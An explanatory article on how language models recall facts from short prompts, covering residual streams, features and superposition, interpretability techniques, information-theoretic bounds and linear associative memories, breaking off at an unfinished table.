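# How language models generate rich outputs from sparse inputs: factual recall from a short prompt

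## Background: from a short prompt to a long answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. After training on very large collections of text, the models can state a great many facts without looking them up, an ability researchers call factual recall. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies how this ability works inside the network by trying to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. The field is needed because, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

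When someone types "Write a biography of Michael Jordan", a model can answer with a page of mostly correct prose about basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. The six-word prompt contains nothing about Jordan except his name. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) uses this case to argue that the network does not assemble the biography's content from the input. The content must therefore come from what the model retained from training, but this doesn't explain how six words bring out these facts rather than the millions of others the model can produce.

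### What the model does with the prompt

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs from model to model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the athlete Michael Jordan as its main example and treats his name as two tokens, "Michael" and "Jordan".

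Each token then becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-3, an older OpenAI model whose dimensions are public, the list has 12,288 entries. At this stage the vector for "Jordan" reflects only the token and at most its place in the text, so it is the same whether the word refers to the athlete or the country. The layers that follow, 96 of them in GPT-3, add everything that ties the vector to the athlete. Each layer has two parts that do different jobs.

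The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head at the position of "Jordan" assigns a share of its attention to each position up to and including its own, takes information from each in proportion to that share, and adds the result to the vector at "Jordan". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the mathematics of this operation to show that where a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. Because heads never draw on later positions, the vector at "Michael" cannot contain anything about the surname after it, and "Jordan" is the earliest position where the model can represent the full name.

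The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently of the other positions. It first multiplies the vector by a large matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer list of numbers, four times as long in GPT-3. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each number. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the resulting list are the layer's neurons. A second matrix, the down-projection, converts the list back to the original length, and the model adds the result to the layer's input vector.

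After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model then turns these scores into probabilities. For a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a well-trained model gives "basketball" a high probability. The model also computes a prediction at every other position, but it uses only the final position's prediction to extend the text.

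### The residual stream, weights and activations

No layer in this sequence overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output, so the vector at a position is always a running total:

vector after layer *n* = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention and MLP layers up to *n*

This running total is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Layers communicate through it, because what an early layer adds stays available to every later one unless some layer cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads cancel earlier additions in this way, presumably because space in the stream is scarce.

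A language model involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights, also called parameters, are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt, including the residual stream and the values of the neurons. If the six-word prompt comes to six tokens, the residual stream at any one layer of GPT-3 holds 6 × 12,288 = 73,728 numbers. The model has 175 billion weights, which is more than two million for each number in the stream at that layer. Beckmann compares the difference between weights and activations to the one philosophers draw between standing and occurrent beliefs. An association between Jordan and basketball is present in the weights even while the model is processing a soup recipe, but it appears in the activations only when a text triggers it.

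### Features as directions

A list of 12,288 numbers is not legible as it stands. The usual way to interpret it is to suppose that it is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "the first name is Michael", and the supposition is that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as

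**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where **x** is the vector of activations, **b** is a constant offset, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the present input.

A toy case with two dimensions shows how one reads a feature off a vector. Let the direction for "first name Michael" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "surname Jordan" be (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to it. A position that carries both names then holds their sum, (−0.2, 1.4). To read a feature, take the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction, that is, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

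- Michael: 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = −0.12 + 1.12 = 1
- Jordan: (−0.8) × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1

Both features are present at full strength. If the text had named Michael Phelps, the vector would have contained only the Michael direction, (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the Jordan direction would have been −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A direction represents each name, so neither entry of the vector stands for a name by itself. Matrix multiplication computes many dot products at once, so a layer of the network can detect features stored in this form in a single step. For the model to answer "basketball", then, some layer has to add a vector with a strong component along a basketball direction to a stream that did not already have one.

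The hypothesis that features are directions has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line. There is also no agreed definition of "feature". Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

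Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions or neurons, by letting features share them. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how three features can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature active alone at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the others, and a ReLU sets the spurious negative readings to zero. The arrangement fails when all three features are equally active, because their directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together, which is true of most facts about most people.

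The room for such sharing grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Sanderson and Sun cite an estimate that a space of GPT-3's width holds well over 40 billion directions if angles of 85 degrees count as nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition directly, but on a much smaller scale. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained small networks on artificial data and saw superposition appear as the features became rarer. They said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real models. Researchers do find that single neurons in real models are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

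### One token at a time

Each run of the model produces probabilities for the next token. The program around the model uses them to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare this to restoring a film script with the assistant's lines torn off. A machine that predicts the next word can restore those lines by adding each word to the script before predicting the next.

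A 400-token biography thus takes 400 runs. According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run uses only the weights and the text so far. The model does not need to contain a finished biography when it starts to write. But every token it produces, including any wrong one, becomes part of the input to all later runs.

### Ablation, patching and probing

Researchers have three main techniques for finding which activations matter to an answer. One is ablation, which removes an activation, usually by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measures how the output changes. If the answer gets worse, the model was using that activation, but the test doesn't show what information it carried. It could have been the subject, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a place.

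Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If patching an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", this suggests that the activation carries the identity of the landmark.

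A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text is about an athlete. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information in an easily accessible form, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) explains, but it does not show that the model uses it.

Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient to produce an answer or necessary for it, and the two tests can disagree. Researchers test sufficiency by copying activations from a run that gives the answer into one that does not, and they test necessity by copying in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of backup heads, which are normally idle but become active when another head is disabled. In one measurement they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so ablation can make an important component look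 minor.

A failed probe is also weak evidence. Shi and colleagues analyze a case in which two rarely active features share one dimension. A linear readout explains at most half the variance of either feature, while a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

Better tools still give only a partial view. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced chains of features through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

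### Recall, copying and lookup

A fact can also reach the answer without being recalled from the weights. If the user pastes an article about Jordan into the prompt, the model can copy his shirt number from it. One well-understood mechanism for copying is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of "Jordan". This also works for invented names. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads in models with as few as two attention layers and no MLP layers.

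Many chat products can also search the web or a company's files. The program places the documents it finds in the prompt, and the model uses them as it would a pasted article. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In research on factual recall, "retrieval" instead means returning associations from the model's own weights, without any outside document.

Recall from the weights can be very simple. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a model with no layers, which only turns tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. This model can still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and it can't be copying "Obama" from the prompt because the word isn't there. Experiments on recall also use prompts that contain a name and a question but no answer. Recall and copying are harder to separate in a long biography, where the model may recall "Chicago Bulls" in the first paragraph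 and copy it from its own text in the third.

Two accounts of what the layers do with features are relevant to pure recall. In the older one, feature combination, a network builds complex features from simpler ones, as when an image model combines edges into textures and textures into objects. Beckmann proposes adding a second operation, feature recall, in which an active feature triggers associated features that training has stored in the weights.

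## Why the answer cannot be assembled from the prompt

Well before language models could write biographies, the standard account of deep networks was that they combine simple features into more complex ones. In a review article for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a deep network as a stack of simple modules, each of which turns the representation it receives into a slightly more abstract one. When the input is an image, features in the first layer typically represent edges at particular places and orientations. The second layer detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. The network learns all of these features from data, without engineers designing them.

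Several layers help because pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, may have very different pixels if the dog has moved, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. A classifier that works directly on pixels can't group the two Samoyed photographs together and exclude the wolf. A deep network can, because each layer amplifies differences that matter to the task and suppresses some that don't.

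### From cat neurons to chairs

Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) traces this design to neuroscience. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge in one orientation at one position. Complex cells took input from many simple cells and responded to the same edge across a range of positions. In 1979 Fukushima built the same two stages into the Neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of detectors with layers that averaged over neighbouring detectors. It recognised handwritten digits well, but networks this deep were hard to train because the error signals that adjust the weights tended to shrink towards zero or grow out of control as they passed through the layers. Deep networks came back after 2010 with better training methods and faster hardware. In 2012, according to LeCun and colleagues, one almost halved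 the error rate of the best competing methods on a set of about a million web images in 1,000 classes.

Buckner is interested in an old problem about abstract ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Buckner thinks deep networks show what Locke may have meant. They transform the examples, layer by layer, until triangles of all shapes lie closer to one another than to any square, without storing a picture of a triangle with contradictory properties. He calls the differences a network has to overcome (size, position, angle of view) nuisance variation. For a given range of tasks, he counts one representation as more abstract than another if it tolerates more of this variation.

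In a footnote, Buckner distinguishes discarding irrelevant differences between features from merely composing parts into wholes, which he thinks shallow networks can do just as well. The combination account therefore covers both operations, and each takes many inputs to few outputs.

The results he reports were impressive for their time. Networks found chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, and chairs were the hardest of the 20 classes in that test. The Go program AlphaGo used deep networks to judge board positions and a search to explore possible moves. Without the search, its networks still won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong older program that simulates more than 100,000 games per turn.

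### A circle detector

Beckmann gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes a 9×9 image of a circle and has two 3×3 kernels, which are grids of weights. It lays each kernel over one block of the image at a time, multiplies every weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the results. One kernel matches a rising diagonal stroke and the other a falling one. A kernel gives 3 on a block that matches it perfectly, one for each pixel of the stroke, and 1 on a block with the opposite stroke, because the two strokes overlap only at the centre pixel.

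Beckmann gives these values for the first kernel in the top two blocks. The rest follow from the symmetry of the circle:

| Block of the image | Rising-stroke kernel | Falling-stroke kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 1 |

(In steps of three pixels, a 3×3 kernel would actually stop at nine places in a 9×9 image, not four. The example works if one ignores the other five blocks or shrinks the image to 6×6, and nothing in the argument depends on which.)

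Each column of the table is a 2×2 map. In the second stage, the network stacks the two maps and applies a 2×2×2 kernel with the same arrangement of values. If the kernel repeats the eight numbers exactly, the circle scores 4 × 3² + 4 × 1² = 40. A large X has the same four strokes, but with the rising and falling ones swapped. Each 3 in the kernel then multiplies a 1, and each 1 multiplies a 3, so the X scores 8 × 3 = 24. The circle feature therefore responds more strongly to the circle than to the X, even though both contain the same strokes.

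The circuit reduces 81 pixels to eight numbers, then reduces those eight to one. Its weights specify the pattern to look for, and everything else comes from the image. Beckmann remarks that it would be odd to say this circuit retrieves information about circles.

### What combination explains well

The account is strong at explaining success on new cases. A network that has learned edges and motifs can recognise a chair that was in none of its training images, because the new chair consists of familiar parts. LeCun and colleagues quantify this advantage by noting that *n* features, each present or absent, allow 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 features cover about a million cases, most of which the network need not have seen. They find similar hierarchies in language, from sounds to syllables, words and sentences. The account also covers much of a biography, because the grammar, the order of events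 and the choice of "he" or "she" follow patterns that apply to people the model has never read about.

They add, however, that this advantage depends on the data having an appropriate structure of components. A person's name and career do not have one. For example, knowing that Michael Phelps is a swimmer and Jordan Spieth is a golfer does not help a model work out that Michael Jordan played basketball.

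The same review describes a case that combination does not easily explain. In the early neural language models it discusses, each word enters as a list of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which identifies the word but contains nothing else about it. Yet the first layer gives "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" very similar vectors, with features that, as LeCun and colleagues observe, "were not explicitly present in the input". Multiplying a matrix by such a list returns the weights that belong to that word. The review discusses memory separately, but only in terms of modules that hold on to earlier input, as in a network that reads a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and then answers "where is Frodo now?".

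Reversing a pure combination account, so that it runs from abstractions to examples, can explain detailed output but not factual recall. Buckner describes networks that work in this direction and generate pictures of new chairs in many shapes and poses, with far more detail than the label "chair" contains. Any plausible chair will do, so the network can fill in the details freely as long as they fit together. A biography, however, has to give the birthplace of one particular man, and a plausible guess is usually wrong.

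### Counting the bits

A rough calculation shows how much of a biography is missing from the prompt. Suppose a model can write about a million people, each equally likely to be the subject of the next request. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose also that a biography states thirty attributes, such as birthplace, employer and spouse, each with a thousand equally likely values. Each attribute then takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits to specify, so all thirty take about 300. The name can supply at most 20 of these bits. If the model has no search tool, the other 280 can come only from its weights.

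The name does still determine the biography. If the million biographies are fixed and a reader already has all of them, 20 bits are enough to identify one. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a source that can send only two messages. It conveys at most 1 bit each time, however complex the messages are. Describing a biography to someone who doesn't have the collection takes 300 bits. The whole collection therefore takes a million times 300 bits, or about 37 megabytes, and a model that needs only the name must have the equivalent of it in its weights.

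These assumptions are too simple. Some values are much more common than others. For example, a yes-or-no attribute that is true of nine people in ten carries only 0.47 bits instead of 1. Attributes also overlap, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. But even if such regularities removed two thirds of the total, a biography would still need 100 bits, compared with 20 for the name, and the size of the collection would still grow in proportion to the number of people in it.

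Someone might also object that the typed name has more than 20 bits in it. "Michael Jordan" has 14 characters, which makes 112 bits at 8 bits per character. Those bits give the spelling, however. If Jordan had a name 300 characters long, his birthplace would be no easier to find in it. What matters is how much the name has to do with the facts, and there is an exact way to express this. The mutual information *I*(*F*; *P*) between a person's facts *F* and the prompt *P* is the number of bits by which, on average, learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain, is

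*I*(*F*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*F*; *T*(*P*))

for every fixed procedure *T*. However elaborate the procedure, its output carries no more information about the facts than the prompt did. Randomness does not help much either, because the probability of gaining *d* bits in this way shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ᵈ, as it does for lucky guesses.

An untrained network with random weights is a procedure of this kind, so extra layers won't enable it to name Jordan's sport except by luck. A trained network does better only because training has made its weights *W* depend on the facts. The weights then count as a second input, and the limit becomes

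*I*(*F*; answer) ≤ *I*(*F*; *P*) + *I*(*F*; *W* | *P*)

where the first term is what the name itself gives away and the second is what the weights add for someone who already has the name. If names had no connection at all with careers, birthplaces and the rest, the first term would be zero and all the factual content would have to come through the weights. The text that the model has already written doesn't change this, because the model produced it from the same prompt and the same weights.

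### A bound without probabilities

A second version of the argument does not require anyone to say how likely the facts are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program, together with any input it needs, that prints the text and stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as

*K*(*x*) = min { *l*(*p*) + *l*(*y*) : *p*(*y*) = *x* }

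where *p* is a program, *y* is its input, *p*(*y*) = *x* means that the program prints *x* when it runs on *y*, and *l* is length in bits. A language model that always picks the most probable next token fits this definition. The code that runs the network is the program, the prompt and the weights are its input, and it prints the answer. The shortest description of the answer can't be longer than this particular description, so

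*K*(answer) ≤ *K*(prompt) + *K*(weights) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that covers the code for running the network. It is the same for every prompt and every answer. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the random numbers count as a third input.

For a single biography this bound is almost useless, because the code could easily take more than 300 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is generally imprecise for short texts. Grünwald and Vitányi show that changing the programming language can shift it by a constant, so they apply it to texts of growing length. The bound is more useful for all million biographies together, because the code still counts only once. If the table of facts has no description shorter than its 300 million bits, and the names take up 20 million, then the weights must supply about 280 million bits, minus the constant.

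GPT-3's 175 billion weights have plenty of room for this. How many bits a weight holds in practice has to be measured, but theory gives some idea for the simplest case, a memory made of one matrix with *d*² weights. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the largest number of associations *p* that such a memory can hold is given by *p* log *p* = *d*²/2, so its capacity grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights.

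### Why length alone proves nothing

The bound concerns the shortest description of the answer, which may be very much shorter than the answer itself. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits of π. Judged by their frequencies, the digits look like random draws from 0 to 9. Coding them in groups of three, with 10 bits per group, still takes about 33 billion bits. But Alice can send a formula instead,

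π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

and tell the recipient how many digits to compute. A fixed program can print as many digits as anyone wants.

A long answer to a short prompt is not by itself evidence of stored content. A program can respond to "Count to ten thousand" with nearly 39,000 digits using only a rule for getting from one number to the next. To apply the counting argument to biographies, we have to show that no such rule generates the facts in them.

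The main reason to think the answer cannot be assembled from the prompt is that these facts are contingent. Beckmann contrasts the association between Michael Jordan and basketball, which could have been otherwise, with the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried", which is part of what the word means. Contingency alone isn't quite enough, since contingent facts can also follow a rule. Nearly every car sold in Britain has its steering wheel on the right, and a model could store that once for all of them, but there is no known rule like this for athletes' birthplaces.

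Very few of the possible tables of facts follow a useful rule. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than *m* bits, which is too few to produce every text. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that less than a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all texts of a given length can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For *k* = 20, that is less than one in a million. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* explains that texts that cannot be shortened have no pattern, because anyone who found one could use it to write a shorter description. If someone filled in the table of a million biographies with values drawn at random, it would almost certainly have no pattern either.

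Real biographies are not random draws, so the argument is not a proof when applied to them. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary text, and a compression program such as gzip gives only an upper limit. Mathematics therefore does not rule out some undiscovered formula that produces the birthplaces of a million people. We doubt that such a formula exists because of what we know about how people come to be born where they are, and that seems more than good enough.

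### Pure memorisation

Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reach a related conclusion by asking what a network could compute in the intermediate steps of recalling a fact. They had isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, in which the small open model Pythia 2.8B looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes, but they could not explain how those layers did it. In the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, a series about how language models recall facts, they ask whether there was a general reason for the failure.

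The post defines a task as pure memorisation if known examples don't help with new ones beyond showing the base rates of the answers. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help in working out Donovan Mitchell's. For an unfamiliar player, the best guess is a team with many players. In a generalisation task, the known examples contain rules that also apply to new ones. The post illustrates the difference with two sets of red and blue points. In one, the colours form a checkerboard of nine clusters, so a new point probably has the same colour as its neighbours. In the other, the researchers assigned the colours at random, so getting them right requires memorising every point.

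A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes an input so specifically that it is of little use for any other input. A macrofeature, such as "lies in the top left cluster" or "first name is George", describes a general property that many examples share, which may or may not be relevant to the task.

The argument is that pure memorisation has no relevant macrofeatures, because if one were available, the network could use it to make better guesses about new cases, and the task would not be pure memorisation. Anything the network computes between the name and the answer must therefore be either an irrelevant macrofeature or some arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. The team found irrelevant macrofeatures in Pythia. For example, "first name is George" survives through the five layers because the residual stream carries it along, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the sport.

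The post illustrates an arbitrary mixture with a hypothetical neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The table below extends this to three invented neurons and four athletes. A positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball.

| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James (basketball) | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
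| Michael Jordan (basketball) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Aaron Judge (baseball) | 1 | −4 | 1 | −2 |
| George Brett (baseball) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The totals are all correct, but no single neuron separates the two sports. Neuron A is positive for James and Judge, who have nothing relevant in common. The only accurate way to describe it is to list its column of numbers. In the post's terms, each neuron is a lookup table, the network's output is the sum of these tables, and training sets their entries so that they add up to the right answers.

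One can write out such a table for any neuron in any network, as long as the set of possible inputs is finite. An edge detector in an image network also has a column of outputs, one for each picture, but a shorter and more useful description is that the values are high for pictures with a vertical edge on the left. The same edge helps the network recognise doors, chairs and letters, including ones it has never seen. Pure memorisation has no shorter description, so it cannot be explained in layers the way recognising a circle can, because it has no intermediate features that correspond to the circle's strokes.

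"Plays basketball" is a very relevant macrofeature, but the Google DeepMind team argue that it isn't available while the model is doing the lookup, because it is the result of the lookup. Once the model has retrieved it, later layers can combine it with other features in the usual way.

Most of this argument is true by definition, so it is hard to dispute but limited in what it establishes. It rules out explanations in which every intermediate step has its own meaning. The model still combines information arithmetically, since the totals in the table are sums of several neurons' outputs. Nor does the argument show that the model contains a tidy "Michael Jordan" feature with his facts attached. The team suggest that the neurons might instead work like many weak classifiers, each slightly better than chance, whose errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. They also suggest giving up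 on explaining how the network finds a fact and asking which training texts made it give that answer.

### What the name does contribute

Real factual recall may combine memorisation with shortcuts. The Google DeepMind team place many real tasks in a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, adding "s" forms most English plurals, but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Facts about the same thing can also tend to go together, such as an athlete's team and sport, and it can be more efficient to memorise them jointly than separately.

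Names also carry some clues. The team chose the task of recalling athletes' sports because it looked close to pure memorisation, but a probe trained only on the vector of the name's last token, before any layer had processed it, still predicted the sport better than an uninformed guess. A name can also suggest where someone's family comes from, and the popularity of sports varies by country. A model can use such clues to guess about people it has no facts for, but Pythia's accuracy on the athletes was well above what the team thought such heuristics could achieve. In the earlier inequality, *I*(*F*; *P*) is greater than zero but far too small to account for the answers.

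Recall still has to start by combining parts of the prompt. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the athlete, so the model has to detect that the two occur together before it can return anything about him. In Beckmann's idealised version, an attention head brings the Michael feature to the position of "Jordan", and the up-projection of an MLP layer combines the two into a single Michael Jordan feature, much as strokes are combined into a circle. But recognising the name only provides the 20 bits in the rough count above, which are enough to pick out one person among a million but supply no information about basketball.

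The last step could also be described as detection, but the model would still need the fact stored in its weights before the prompt arrives. On this description, the model has a basketball detector that responds to "Michael" together with "Jordan", "LeBron" together with "James", and so on for every basketball player it can identify. This is a legitimate description of the arithmetic, and how far it differs from recall is a fair question. But the pattern the detector matches is a list of basketball players, and that list is the stored fact. Unlike a circle detector, which can recognise circles that were never in its training data, this detector fails on any player missing from the list, apart from what it can guess from the name.

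## How weights return stored content

In its simplest form, the stored content is a table. In the table below, each row is an entity, each column is an attribute, and a 1 means that training has linked the two.

| | basketball | baseball | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Jordan also spent a season in minor-league baseball, so a trained model would probably have a small positive number there instead of a 0.)

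The table is a matrix of nine weights. If earlier layers have recognised Jordan and neither of the other two, the matrix receives the input (1, 0, 0), and the product is

1 × (1, 0, 1) + 0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1)

The output is Jordan's row, which contains both basketball and Chicago, although only one number in the input is nonzero. A longer row would add his birthplace, college and shirt number to the output in the same multiplication, whether or not they were relevant to the prompt.

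### One product, two readings

One can also work out the product column by column. Each column lists the athletes who have one attribute, and the output for that attribute is the dot product of the input with the column. Suppose the recognition is less clear-cut, with 0.9 for Jordan and 0.2 for Duncan:

- By rows: 0.9 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) = (1.1, 0, 0.9)
- By columns: basketball = 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.1; baseball = 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0; Chicago = 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9

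The matrix can be read by columns or by rows, and both readings use the same multiplications in a different order. The columns are three pattern detectors, much like the circle detector, and the pattern for basketball is "Jordan or Duncan". The rows are three records, and the input determines how much of each record goes into the output.

Beckmann bases feature recall on the reading by rows. He defines it as the operation in which "input feature activations scale stored weight vectors, thereby retrieving associated output feature activations". A single input feature can retrieve one or many output features. But every matrix product can be read both ways, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which reading describes a given layer.

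Beckmann prefers "feature recall" to "factual recall" as the general term partly because the recalled content can be false. If training had put a 1 in Duncan's baseball column, the matrix would return baseball for him just as it returns basketball. Feature recall also doesn't require language. Beckmann suggests that in a network that reads handwritten digits, an active circle feature could retrieve a row of weights for the digits that typically contain circles (0, 6, 8 and 9).

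### Keys that overlap

In the table, each entity has its own row. Two papers showed that a matrix can return stored content without a separate row for each entity. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) wanted a memory that tolerates damage, a property that people usually credited to holograms. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) modelled one group of neurons that projects to another. Both papers describe what researchers now call a linear associative memory.

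Each association in such a memory consists of a key **k**, which serves as the cue, and a value **v**, which the memory should return. The outer product of the two, **k** ⊗ **v**, is a grid that contains every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. To store many associations, one adds up their grids:

**M** = **k**₁ ⊗ **v**₁ + **k**₂ ⊗ **v**₂ + **k**₃ ⊗ **v**₃ + …

In Anderson's version, this means that each connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities, so the learning rule uses only information available at that connection. Multiplying the memory by the first key gives

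**k**₁**M** = (**k**₁·**k**₁) **v**₁ + (**k**₁·**k**₂) **v**₂ + (**k**₁·**k**₃) **v**₃ + …

If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the value that belongs to the key. The remaining terms are interference, or crosstalk in Kohonen's wording. Each is the value of another association, scaled by the overlap (the dot product) between the two keys. If all the keys are perpendicular, the overlaps are zero and recall is perfect. The table of three athletes is a special case in which each key has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

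Names make poor keys because people share them. Let the key for Michael Jordan be the sum of a "Michael" direction and a "Jordan" direction, each multiplied by 0.71 so that the key has length 1. (The exact number is 1/√2, whose square is ½.) With a key for the swimmer Michael Phelps built in the same way, a memory that stores both men looks like this:

| | basketball | Chicago | swimming |
|---|---|---|---|
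| Michael | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Jordan | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Phelps | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Neither man has his own row, and the "Michael" row blends facts about both. Multiplying by Jordan's key adds 0.71 times the first row to 0.71 times the second, which gives 1 for basketball, 1 for Chicago and ½ for swimming. The ½ for swimming is interference. The two keys share one of their two directions, so their overlap is ½, and the lookup returns half of Phelps's value along with Jordan's.

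Basketball still scores higher than swimming. But if the memory also stores the Olympic swimmers Michael Gross and Michael Klim, each adds ½ to swimming's score. Swimming then reaches 1½, and the memory returns the wrong sport for Jordan. A second basketball player called Michael would add ½ to basketball's score.

Partial matches also allow recall from imperfect cues. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 points, with only 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the full matrix's 19,600. It still reconstructed two stored patterns, with some gaps, from cues that resembled them. A key that matches by half returns half the value, which causes both this tolerance and the interference.

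When the keys are numerous and unrelated, much of the interference cancels because the overlaps are small and random in sign. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate the remaining interference for *n* associations in a *d* × *d* matrix with random keys and values. The right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √*n*/*d*, and the highest wrong score is about √(2*n* ln *n*)/*d*. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 10,000 associations, the highest wrong score is about 0.43, so the right answer normally comes first. With 100,000 associations it is about 1.5, so for a typical key at least one wrong answer outscores the right one. The estimate reaches 1 at the capacity limit given earlier. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for large matrices beyond this limit, almost certainly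 no choice of weights gets every answer right.

The same construction can also store next-token predictions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version by Bietti and colleagues in which a single matrix replaces the MLP layer. Its keys are the vectors of individual tokens. The value for each token is a sum over the vocabulary, with every possible next token weighted by the logarithm of its probability. One multiplication then ranks every possible next token.

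### What the non-linearity adds

An MLP layer can remove interference before it reaches the values. Beckmann explains this with an idealised layer with one neuron per person. The up-projection measures how well the input matches each person's key, the non-linear function sets weak matches to zero, and the down-projection adds the values of the neurons still active. In the simplest working example, Michael Jordan's neuron has a weight of 1 for "Michael", a weight of 1 for "Jordan" and a constant bias of −1.

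| Name in the text | Match with Jordan's key | After adding the bias | After ReLU | Jordan neuron's output |
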